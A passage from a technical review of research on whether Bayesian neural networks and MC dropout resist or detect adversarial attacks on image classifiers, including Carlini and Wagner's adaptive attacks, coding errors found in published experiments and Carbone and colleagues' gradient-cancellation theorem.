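At ε = 0.2, the attack changed almost every label on the ordinary network, but on the HMC network it did only slightly better than noise. Gal and Smith concluded that the attack fails against HMC.

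The gap between attack and noise is small partly because the HMC network performed poorly on noise, which changed 23% of its labels, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues later found the same kind of weakness in HMC networks on corrupted digits. The HMC network's average entropy was also nearly as high with noise (0.53) as under attack (0.59), much as Rawat and colleagues had found for their four BNNs.

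At ε = 0.1, the ordinary network's entropy averaged 0.45, almost the same as the HMC network's 0.47, because many images were between classes. At ε = 0.2, the attack had pushed them into the wrong class and the entropy fell to 0.03. High entropy can therefore mean that an attack has moved an image only part of the way to the wrong class, and the HMC network's entropy might also have fallen under a stronger attack. The averages include images that kept their correct label, so we cannot tell from them how confident the HMC network was on the 32% it got wrong.

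The attack may have been weak, because it drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient calculation. This prevents it from exploiting quirks of a fixed set of samples, as an attack did in Bekasov and Murray's experiment, but makes each gradient noisy. If the standard deviation of one pixel's gradient across sampled networks is three times its mean, a single network gives the correct direction only 63% of the time, and the average of ten networks gives it 85% of the time. Momentum and repeated steps reduce the noise, but over many draws the steps still follow the average of the networks' separate gradients, the weaker method that Rawat and colleagues had avoided.

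Feng and colleagues later said that another group had erred by computing the attack's gradient on one randomly chosen network. Their own attack used the averaged prediction of ten networks at each step and broke HMC networks on ordinary MNIST, at the larger limit of ε = 0.3. They re-examined several earlier claims that BNNs are robust, but not the Manifold MNIST result, and nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with a stronger attack. Because the two studies used different data, limits and networks, the original result has been neither confirmed nor refuted directly.

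### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

HMC takes too much computation for most practical networks, so Gal and Smith compared it with MC dropout on ordinary MNIST. They again decoded each grid point of a two-dimensional map of codes into an image. The two methods' mutual information correlated, but dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where its mutual information was close to zero and HMC's was not.

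Smith and Gal had found such regions earlier in the same year. In some, the predictive entropy was high but the mutual information was low, because the sampled networks agreed that the image was ambiguous. A detector based on predictive entropy would reject these images, while one based on mutual information would accept them. In other regions, the networks agreed on a confident label, and both detectors would fail. Smith and Gal attribute these regions to dropout's tendency to settle around a single peak of the posterior.

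*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) also found that Gaussian processes and BNNs became less certain away from the training data, while dropout's uncertainty stayed more uniform across the input space. The researchers had expected dropout to behave like a Gaussian process because the two are mathematically connected.

An attacker can find holes in the dropout network's uncertainty without using gradients. Gal and Smith queried the network at each point on the map, selected points with low mutual information, and decoded those furthest from any training point. The network labelled 76% of the resulting garbage images with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% of those made with the fast gradient method. They generated only 15 images, so the difference amounts to two or three images. The search shows that dropout fails the uncertainty condition, but the images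 are not small alterations of real digits.

An attacker can also use gradients to manipulate the uncertainty itself. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tests this on a small variational BNN trained on MNIST, with a filter that keeps only the inputs with the lowest predictive entropy. Before the attack, the filter mostly kept digits and rejected images from another dataset, notMNIST. After small changes to the images, the filter no longer separated digits from notMNIST images.

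To fill the holes, Gal and Smith trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and combined them. The mutual information of such an ensemble has two parts:

ensemble mutual information = average mutual information within each network + disagreement between the networks

Each "network" here is a dropout network that produces many sampled predictions, and the disagreement is the mutual information between the networks' averaged predictions. Suppose an ensemble has two such networks and an image falls into a hole in both, so the first part is zero. If one network predicts a 3 with certainty and the other a 5, the second part is 1 bit and the ensemble detects the image. If both predict a 3 with certainty, the second part is also zero and the ensemble does not detect the image.

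The ensemble had fewer holes than a single dropout network or an ensemble of ordinary networks, and it was slightly more resistant to attack. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, MIM changed 37% of the labels from a single dropout network and 26% of the labels from an ensemble of four. At ε = 0.175, it changed 91% and 79%, so most attacks still succeeded against both.

Gal and Smith used mutual information to detect adversarial images of cats and dogs. A single dropout network had an AUC of 0.63, and an ensemble of five had 0.77. For adversarial images that had fooled the classifier, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.74. With the ensemble, a successful adversarial image therefore had lower mutual information than a random clean one about a quarter of the time. The perturbation limit of ε = 0.2 was more than six times the usual limit for small colour photographs, and the attack was not designed to evade the detector.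 The strength of the attack is also unclear, because Gal and Smith name the fast gradient method in the text but MIM in the caption to the results.

Ensembles can also give low uncertainty where it should be high. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles and dropout networks of various sizes on different amounts of data. On CIFAR-10, mutual information collapsed for large networks trained on little data, where in theory it should be highest because many different functions fit the data equally well. They then used mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. For large networks with little data, and for small networks with a lot of data, the AUC was below 0.5, so the house numbers tended to get lower mutual information than ordinary test images. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data.

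Gal and Smith concluded from the comparison with HMC that BNNs need better inference methods. Their map showed no holes for HMC, but it covers only two of the many dimensions in which images can vary. D'Angelo and Henning used one of their infinitely wide networks to test whether accurate inference is enough. They trained it to tell pairs of digits apart, with 1,000 images for each pair, and treated the labels as numbers to predict. Although inference was exact, some pictures of clothing had much lower uncertainty than some test digits.

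## Detecting attacks with dropout uncertainty

Because HMC takes so much computation, many attempts to detect attacks through Bayesian uncertainty have used dropout instead. The first attempts came before Gal and Smith described the holes in dropout's uncertainty. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built a detector that combined dropout uncertainty with an estimate of density, so it drew on both hypotheses.

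### Density in the last layer and variance between dropout runs

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. Suppose an attack makes a network label a 4 as a 9. If the altered image is far from the real 9s, its density among the 9s should be low. But it may lie close to them, either near the boundary between the classes or in a pocket away from that boundary, and its density may then look normal. They hoped uncertainty would reveal some of these cases, and illustrated this with a Gaussian process that was much more uncertain at one point than at another, although both were equally far from the nearest training example.

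To estimate density, they used the activations φ(x) of the network's last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. They placed a Gaussian on the activations of every training image and added up those for the predicted class:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here the xᵢ are the training images with the label that the network gives to x, and σ sets the width of the Gaussians. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network T = 50 times with dropout on and computed the variance of its predictions:

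U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ pₜ‖²

where pₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. If all the runs agree, U is zero. A logistic regression combined the two scores into one.

The detector had to distinguish attacked images both from clean ones and from images with random noise of the same size. This is hard because Rawat and colleagues found that noise and attacks affected their networks' uncertainty in much the same way. Across all the attacks tried, the AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers.

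Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of one of the attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps within the limit ε and is nearly the same as PGD. The first version stopped as soon as the label changed, and the second continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They then counted how often an attack raised an image's uncertainty and how often it lowered the density.

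| Attack | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| BIM, stopping at the label change | 99% | 98% | 83% | 76% |
| BIM, continuing | 61% | 91% | 4% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 98% | 93% | 92% |

When BIM continued past the label change on CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for only 4% of the images. The extra steps had apparently brought the dropout runs into agreement on the wrong label, and the attacker did not need to know about the detector. A detector that simply rejects high uncertainty would have missed most of these images, but the combined detector still had an AUC of 0.95 because density fell for almost all of them. Its logistic regression had also trained on examples from the same attacks, so it could learn to treat unusually low variance as a sign of an attack.

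### Ten detectors and an adaptive attack

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both halves of Feinman and colleagues' method. They considered attackers who do not know about the detector, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know its design but not its trained parameters. Their attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

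‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score of the attacker's chosen label rises relative to the others, and stops falling once that label leads by a set margin. A search over values of c balances the two. This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change and nearly always succeeds, so the researchers judged each detector by the average Euclidean distance the attack had to move an image.

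The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of images under a Carlini-Wagner attack, but their version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible and moved images an average distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner's version minimises that distance and needed only about 0.2. The networks also differed, but the results may differ simply because a much smaller change affects the last layer less. On MNIST, the density detector caught the ordinary attack. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty for low density, much like the one Li and colleagues later used, and the attack evaded the detector.

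Dropout did better, detecting 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. These results used 30 runs per image and an attacker who did not take the detector into account.

The first adaptive attack on the detector also went badly. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose score exceeded all the others whenever the variance passed the detector's threshold, and attacked this combined classifier. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The variance depends on probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude from one image to the next, while the rest of the attack uses the network's raw scores, which vary far less. No single value of c could balance the two, so the optimisation performed poorly and the detection rate overstated how well dropout resists adaptive attacks.

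The second attack left the variance out altogether. It drew K networks, each with a different random set of units switched off, and replaced the loss with the sum of their separate losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σₖ ℓₖ(x′)

If an image makes all K networks predict the same wrong label by a good margin, freshly drawn networks will probably predict it too, and the variance will be low. An attack that minimises a sum of separate losses can keep lowering the losses of networks it has already fooled, as in the two-network example from Rawat and colleagues' experiment. This attack avoids that problem because each ℓₖ stops falling once its network favours the wrong label by the set margin, so only networks that have not reached that margin influence the search.

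This attack fooled the dropout detector 98% of the time. The table gives the average change that Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks needed against five of the detectors.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | About 0.2 |
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial images | 2.26 | Less than 5% more |
| Separate network trained to recognise adversarial images | 2.31 | Less than 5% more |
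| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | – | 34% more |
| Density in the last hidden layer | 3.81 | No protection |
| Dropout variance | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times as much |

Dropout was the only detector that made attacks much harder on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one they had not completely broken. But an L2 change of 1.1 is still invisible on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, it comes to 0.02 per value, less than the customary limit of 8/255 (about 0.03). On MNIST, a change of 3.68 was close to what people can notice.

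The attack needs extra distortion because the attacker does not know which units dropout will switch off. The image therefore has to fool nearly any version of the network, which is almost as hard as fooling a network the attacker cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by training two networks on different parts of the MNIST training set. Images made to fool the first network also fooled the second 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when they allowed 15% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer between networks needed about four times as much distortion as images that do not, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase with dropout.

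Dropout's protection therefore depends on how often different networks make the same mistakes. Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work and might lead to a working detector if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring. The larger changes, still invisible on CIFAR-10, produced images that the network misclassified with certainty, so the fivefold increase does not show that adversarial images lie where the network is uncertain.

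### Variance as a substitute for mutual information

Smith and Gal took up dropout the following year because it had been the partial exception among the failed detectors. They first asked why the variance had worked at all, since it has no obvious basis in information theory. Their answer is that it approximates mutual information. For class j, let pⱼ be the probability from one dropout run and p̄ⱼ its average over all runs. The mutual information can then be written as

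Σⱼ [ average of pⱼ log pⱼ − p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ ]

For p close to 1, log p is approximately p − 1. Substituting this gives

Σⱼ [ average of (pⱼ² − pⱼ) − (p̄ⱼ² − p̄ⱼ) ]

The average of pⱼ is p̄ⱼ, so those terms cancel and leave

Σⱼ [ average of pⱼ² − p̄ⱼ² ]

This is the variance of each class probability, added up over the classes, and it equals Feinman and colleagues' U(x).

The approximation is better for some predictions than for others. The table shows three pairs of networks on a two-class problem. Mutual information is in nats, to match the natural logarithm in the derivation.

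| Network A | Network B | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.480 | 0.637 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Variance ranks the second pair above the third, and mutual information reverses that order. In the third pair, both networks confidently predict the same label, but one gives the alternative label seven times as much probability as the other does. Mutual information is more sensitive than variance to this kind of disagreement. A successful attack often leaves the networks in roughly this state, so a detector based on mutual information could in principle catch some images that one based on variance would miss.

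Smith and Gal then compared mutual information with predictive entropy along two kinds of path from one MNIST digit to another. The first mixed the pixels, so the halfway image was two faint digits laid over each other. The second mixed the digits' codes in an autoencoder and decoded the result, which gives a single ambiguous digit that still looks handwritten. Predictive entropy rose along both paths wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked clearly along the pixel path but stayed roughly constant along the path through the codes. The same difference appeared in halfway images between 3,000 random points of different classes.

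The experiment supports Smith and Gal's preference for mutual information, which rose for unfamiliar images but not for images that were merely ambiguous. It does not test whether mutual information detects attacks, because a halfway blend can change a pixel by as much as 0.5 and nobody chose these images to make the dropout runs agree.

### Cats and dogs

Carlini and Wagner had warned that success on MNIST often does not carry over to photographs, so Smith and Gal also tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a deep image classifier, already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, and replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. The rest of the network stayed deterministic, so the 20 dropout runs for each image differed only in which of the final features they used.

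The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The attacks were a single gradient step, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM). These are the results for the dropout network:

| Attack | ε | Labels changed | AUC, mutual information | AUC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5/255 | 56% | 0.557 | 0.426 |
| BIM | 5/255 | 90% | 0.728 | 0.071 |
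| MIM | 5/255 | 92% | 0.657 | 0.048 |
| One step | 10/255 | 55% | 0.529 | 0.480 |
| BIM | 10/255 | 92% | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| MIM | 10/255 | 91% | 0.661 | 0.053 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. Even at its best AUC, 0.728, an ordinary image scored higher than an attacked one in more than a quarter of pairs. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

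For predictive entropy, an AUC of 0.071 means that a random attacked image had higher entropy than a random unattacked one only 7% of the time, so the network was usually more certain about the attacked images. On MNIST, Rawat and colleagues, among others, had found that one-step attacks raised predictive entropy. Here the one-step attack gave an AUC close to chance, and the attacks with many steps lowered entropy sharply. This fits the earlier argument that a single step may leave an image between classes, and matches what happened when Feinman and colleagues let BIM continue on CIFAR-10.

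Smith and Gal's explanation was that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. Its dropout layer switched off each feature with a probability of one half, and its accuracy was lower with dropout on. Clean images therefore started with high entropy, and the attacks made the network's predictions more confident. But even with dropout off, the AUC for entropy under BIM was only 0.322, so dropout was not the only cause.

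Reversing the detector, so that it rejects images with unusually low entropy, would give an AUC of 1 − 0.071 = 0.929 under BIM, far better than mutual information achieves. But the reversed detector would first reject the photographs that the network was surest about, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping the attack as soon as the label changed.

### Three errors in the code

Low predictive entropy with high mutual information is possible but odd, because mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Images with very low entropy can have higher mutual information than ordinary images only if the dropout runs give almost identical predictions for the ordinary ones, even when those predictions are uncertain. In 2024, Feng and colleagues examined Smith and Gal's published code and found a more mundane explanation.

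The first error involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance. During training, these come from the current batch of images, but at test time the network should use fixed values saved from training. Smith and Gal's network kept using the current batch's values at test time. Because the code evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images separately, the network rescaled each group using its own statistics. An image's uncertainty could then indicate which group it came from, information that would not be available to a detector in real use.

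The second error was that the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they were on a scale from 0 to 255. Almost every value became 0 or 1, which are only one brightness level apart, so the images all looked nearly the same. The dropout runs gave similar predictions for these images, so their mutual information was very low and the detector accepted them easily.

The faulty noisy images could account for all of the apparent success. Suppose they made up half of the unattacked images and all had lower mutual information than every attacked image. They would then contribute 0.5 to the AUC, and the clean images would have to contribute only 0.228 to reach the reported 0.728. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.46 against clean images alone, which is slightly below chance.

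The same reasoning does not fully explain the reversal in predictive entropy. Even if every faulty image had higher entropy than every attacked one, with an overall AUC of 0.071 the AUC for separating attacked from clean images would be at most 0.14. The batch statistics may have distorted the overall AUC too, so its exact value is unreliable.

The third error was in the attack. A network's last step is normally the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The attack software was designed to take raw scores and apply softmax itself, but the network had already applied it. Feng and colleagues point out that applying softmax twice weakens attacks, because it makes the probabilities more even. With two classes, for example, 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.73 and 0.27.

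The second softmax probably mattered less here than in experiments with ten classes. With only two classes, the loss still rises whenever the probability of the true class falls, so each component of the gradient keeps its sign. Smith and Gal's attacks use those signs to choose their steps, so the second softmax should change the steps only through rounding. With more classes, it can also change the gradient's direction.

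Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the test at ε = 10/255. They measured selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images left after the detector rejects the most uncertain ones. If uncertainty identifies the attacked images, selective accuracy rises as the detector rejects more. It stayed almost flat against the original kind of attack, with ten steps, so detection was no better than chance. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Selective accuracy fell when the attack used 40 steps, because the detector rejected more clean images than attacked ones.

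The gradients also became small during the 40-step attack, a possible sign of gradient masking. The researchers therefore designed a two-stage attack. It first fools the network with dropout switched off, which gives clear gradients, and then takes 40 steps to lower the dropout network's uncertainty. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

Feng and colleagues did not publish corrected AUCs to replace the figures in the table. They also did not examine the code for Gal and Smith's later test on cats and dogs, in which an ensemble of dropout networks reached an AUC of 0.77. It is not known whether that result has the same problems. In August 2026, the page for Smith and Gal's paper on their Oxford research group's site had no correction or reply to the re-analysis.

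### Tests since the correction

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also found no special advantage for mutual information. The study used many measures of uncertainty to separate original images from images altered by PGD. Measures of epistemic uncertainty did worse than measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty, which surprised the researchers. They ran the comparison twice, once assuming that attacked images are more uncertain and once that they are less uncertain. They also noted that an attacker could defeat this kind of detection by keeping the network's aleatoric uncertainty close to its value on the original image.

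*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) treats low predictive entropy as a typical property of adversarial images. Its defence uses this property to correct such images when they reach the classifier.

Other recent work still relies on the original claim. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose sharply when attacks altered photographs of faces, and recommends it as a reliable way to flag suspicious inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) attacked one image given to a classifier that looks for landmines and unexploded shells. The network's uncertainty was 0.222 on the clean image and rose under FGSM to 0.278 at ε = 0.001, 0.434 at 0.01 and 0.555 at 0.05. FGSM is a one-step attack, and one-step attacks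 had produced the same pattern on MNIST eight years earlier. An attacker trying to hide a landmine would have no reason to use only one step.

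## Carbone and colleagues: averaging over networks in directions without data

Feinman and colleagues, like Smith and Gal after them, used uncertainty to reject attacked inputs and accepted that the network would mislabel many of them. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), Carbone, Wicker and colleagues claimed that a BNN can prevent attacks from changing the label. They argued that, in a certain limit, averaging over the posterior removes the gradient an attack would follow. The argument draws on both hypotheses, because the attacks it covers leave the data manifold, and the sampled networks disagree off the manifold. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved a step that the first paper had only conjectured.

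### How the slopes cancel

Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, where x₂ = 0, and that the correct output at each point is x₁. The functions x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂ both fit the data perfectly. An attacker who moves a point down by 0.1 lowers the first function's output by 0.5 and raises the second's by 0.5. The average of the two functions is x₁, which does not change when a point moves vertically.

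Carbone and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks:

1. If a network fits perfectly everywhere on the data manifold, its loss stays at zero as an input moves along the manifold. An attack can gain only by moving at right angles to it. If the data filled the whole space around an input, no such direction would exist, so an input can be vulnerable only where the data occupy a thinner set.
2. For each such network, another network gives the same outputs on the manifold but has the opposite slope off it at the attacked input. To construct it, one adds a function that is zero on the manifold and reverses the slope. A wide enough network can represent the result.
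3. The two networks fit the data equally well. If the prior does not favour either, the posterior gives them equal weight and their slopes cancel.

The papers describe the gradient of the loss, but the result is trivial when the loss is exactly zero. A smooth loss that cannot be negative has a minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero in every direction, even for a single network that is easy to fool. Networks that fit the data perfectly differ in the gradient of their output, and the later theorem is about that gradient.

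The existence of a mirror image for every network does not guarantee cancellation. Far more weight settings might produce functions close to the first network than to its mirror image, and the average would then favour the first. Bortolussi and colleagues close this gap by using the fact that an infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average output at an input x has the form

m(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

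where the xᵢ are the training inputs, the data determine the numbers cᵢ, and k measures how strongly the prior links the outputs at two inputs. For a fully connected network, k depends only on the products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ. Suppose that the manifold is a flat subspace and that an attacker moves x a distance t at right angles to it. The products x·xᵢ do not change, and x·x grows by t². The average output therefore depends on t only through t², so its slope at t = 0 is zero.

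In a fully connected network whose prior is symmetric about zero, the slopes cancel for any input that is zero in all the data, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, even if the network is narrow. Reversing the sign of every first-layer weight on that pixel reverses the slope in the pixel's direction but changes neither the fit to the data nor the prior probability, so the two versions of the network are equally probable.

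### What the theorem assumes

The general result depends on several conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide.
- The data lie on a smooth manifold of lower dimension than the input space. The 2020 paper also assumes unlimited training data. The later theorem holds for any number of examples but requires a flat manifold.
- The prior does not favour one slope over its opposite. The 2020 paper assumes an uninformative prior, such as a very wide normal distribution, and the later one assumes independent normal priors centred on zero.
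- The network has almost no loss anywhere on the manifold. Otherwise the gradient can point along the manifold, where nothing cancels it.
- The average runs over the true posterior, not an approximation.

Like Gal and Smith's invariance condition, the accuracy condition rules out errors among the data, such as those Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds too, provided that each prediction depends mainly on nearby training points. But Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit, and that their result does not guarantee the safety of a BNN trained on finite data.

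Even when all the theorem's conditions hold, a slope of zero at the clean input does not rule out adversarial examples nearby. Suppose the average output at distance t from the clean input is 4 − 100t², where a positive number means the correct class. The slope at t = 0 is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, yet at t = 0.3 the output is −5, which is an error. PGD started from a random point close to the input would begin on a nonzero slope and follow it downhill. In a two-dimensional test by Bortolussi and colleagues, the average slope of the Gaussian process was zero on the data but not away from them. In a case like this, the theorem would describe gradient masking rather than robustness.

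The same test did show cancellation in finite networks. The data lay on a diagonal line, and the researchers measured the average slope at right angles to it. For HMC networks at one noise level, this slope was 0.056 with 16 hidden units and 0.013 with 512. Networks trained in the ordinary way had slopes of 0.43 and 0.12 at those sizes. The slopes of individual HMC networks still varied, because the theorem applies only to their average.

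Both papers use the theorem to explain why a bootstrap ensemble gives no protection. They argue that resampling the training data makes the networks differ along the manifold but not at right angles to it. They cite Bekasov and Murray, whose bootstrap ensemble made confident errors on the spheres. But the attack that found these errors stayed on the sphere, so a lack of variety among the networks away from the data cannot explain them.

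### An example with 784 empty directions

A small calculation illustrates what averaging can do and how it can fail. It is not an experiment, and real networks are less simple. Let a classifier with two classes compute the logit

4 + Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

A positive logit corresponds to the correct class, and a logit of 4 to a probability of 0.98. The 784 inputs uᵢ are zero in all the data, so the weights wᵢ keep their prior, here a standard normal distribution. The attacker may change each uᵢ by up to 0.3.

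The best attack against one sampled network sets each uᵢ to −0.3 where wᵢ is positive and to 0.3 where wᵢ is negative. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of 0.80, so the attack lowers the logit by about 0.3 × 784 × 0.80, or 188, and the network then gives the wrong class a probability close to 1.

A freshly sampled network has weights unrelated to the attack, so the 784 terms partly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which gives the logit a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8.4 across fresh samples. About a third of the networks choose the wrong class, most of them confidently. The averaged probability of the correct class is about 0.68, and the mutual information is about 0.7 bits, compared with zero for the clean input. The attack does not change the predicted label, and the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. But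 random changes of the same size would cause just as much disagreement, as with the corner pixels of MNIST.

Suppose we replace the posterior with a narrow approximation, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05 centred on the attacked network's weights. Networks newly sampled from this distribution have logits with mean −184 and standard deviation 0.4. Every one is confidently wrong, so the uncertainty is practically zero.

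| Networks that classify the altered input | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Averaged probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | −184 | – | 0 |
| Fresh samples from the exact posterior | 4 | 8.4 | 0.68 |
| Fresh samples from the narrow approximation | −184 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 stored samples, attacked together | −15 | 8.4 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the BNN keeps a fixed set of sampled networks, and the attacker knows all of them. The average of 100 random weights is rarely exactly zero, and the attacker can exploit the difference from zero. With K stored networks, the attack moves the mean logit by −188/√K, which is −19 for K = 100. The mean logit would stay positive only with more than about 2,200 stored networks. Bekasov and Murray's attack had exploited a fixed set of samples in the same way.

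The scale of the prior also matters. In the theory of wide networks, the variance of a first-layer weight is usually inversely proportional to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and a standard deviation of 1/√784 = 1/28, the attack changes the sampled network's logit by −6.7, enough to change its label. The logits of freshly sampled networks have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.3, so these networks remain confidently correct. Averaging over networks therefore preserves the correct label here, but uncertainty rises too little to reveal the attack.

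### From 97% to 2%

Carbone and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using HMC and the variational method Bayes by Backprop. They averaged the loss gradient over a growing number of sampled networks. The gradients of single networks were well away from zero, but the average settled close to zero by about 100 samples. They then attacked 500 images at ε = 0.1, using 250 samples for each gradient. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images.

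| Network | Random change | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. It also means that the attacks missed errors within the limit. On MNIST, the HMC network misclassified 15% of the randomly altered digits but only 3% of those altered by PGD. An attacker can use random changes too, so the network's accuracy under attack was at most 85%.

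The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues reports lower figures, also at ε = 0.1 on MNIST but with 50 samples and a different network. PGD failed on 86% of images for the HMC BNN, 51% for the variational BNN and 33% for an ordinary network. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that variational inference can make the posterior too narrow, so that the BNN behaves like a single network, as in the third row of the 784-direction table. They also tried ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and found that it was also less effective against BNNs.

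Feng and colleagues examined the code behind the 2020 results and found faults that weakened the attack:

- The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, as Rawat and colleagues had done. The 2020 theorem is also about the average of the separate gradients.
- The networks' scores before softmax were so large that the computer could not represent the resulting probabilities. If the true label leads by 200, for example, each other label has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then comes out as exactly zero. This happened for a large share of the samples.
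- The attack applied softmax twice, as in Smith and Gal's code. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each probability of 0 into 0.09.

The rounding is in effect accidental gradient masking. It may also explain part of the vanishing that Carbone and colleagues measured, although their single networks clearly had gradients. To get around it, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while building the attack, which reduces a lead of 200 to 2 and leaves a usable gradient. They then tested the altered images on the unchanged network.

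| Network on MNIST | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The fall is only partly due to the coding errors, because Feng and colleagues also used a stronger attack than Carbone and colleagues, with ε = 0.3, the customary limit for MNIST, instead of 0.1, and 40 steps of PGD instead of 15. Another paper by some of the same researchers, on training BNNs with certified robustness, allows a comparison at a single limit. Feng and colleagues found the averaged gradients and the double softmax in its code too. The paper reported 40% accuracy under attack for an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, and Feng and colleagues put the figure at about 6% once the errors are fixed.

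Feng and colleagues also varied ε for networks they had trained themselves and saw no marked advantage for BNNs at smaller limits, though these results depended heavily on random seeds and training settings. They cite Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford thesis, which had found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The journal version of the theorem appeared online in April 2024, shortly before the re-evaluation, so it contains no reply to it.

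In their re-evaluation, Feng and colleagues accept the theorem's analysis of the infinite limit and say only that it does not seem to support the experimental claims. A finite network can have a small average gradient and still be easy to attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. Carbone and colleagues had pointed this out themselves, so they ran the attacks as well as measuring the gradients.

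### Random weights under shifted inputs

In the 784-direction example, the exact posterior protects the label because weights that the data do not constrain stay random. Izmailov and colleagues traced BNN errors on foggy digits to random weights on corner pixels, and found that this randomness also reduces accuracy on photographs. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, an HMC network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network. On clean images, the HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate.

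The same problem arises when two pixels always have equal values in the training data, even if they are not always black. The fit then depends only on the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights stays random. Any fixed linear relation among the inputs has a similar effect. Corruptions such as noise break these relations, and the random part of the weights then affects the prediction.

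In the 784-direction example, the random terms average to zero, so the averaged label stays the same. This is not guaranteed in deeper networks. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so if its input varies around zero with standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.4 instead of the zero it would be without the variation. Random weights can therefore shift the average activations as well as spread them out, which may change the averaged label. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network, the averaged prediction depends on the value of an input that was always zero in training.

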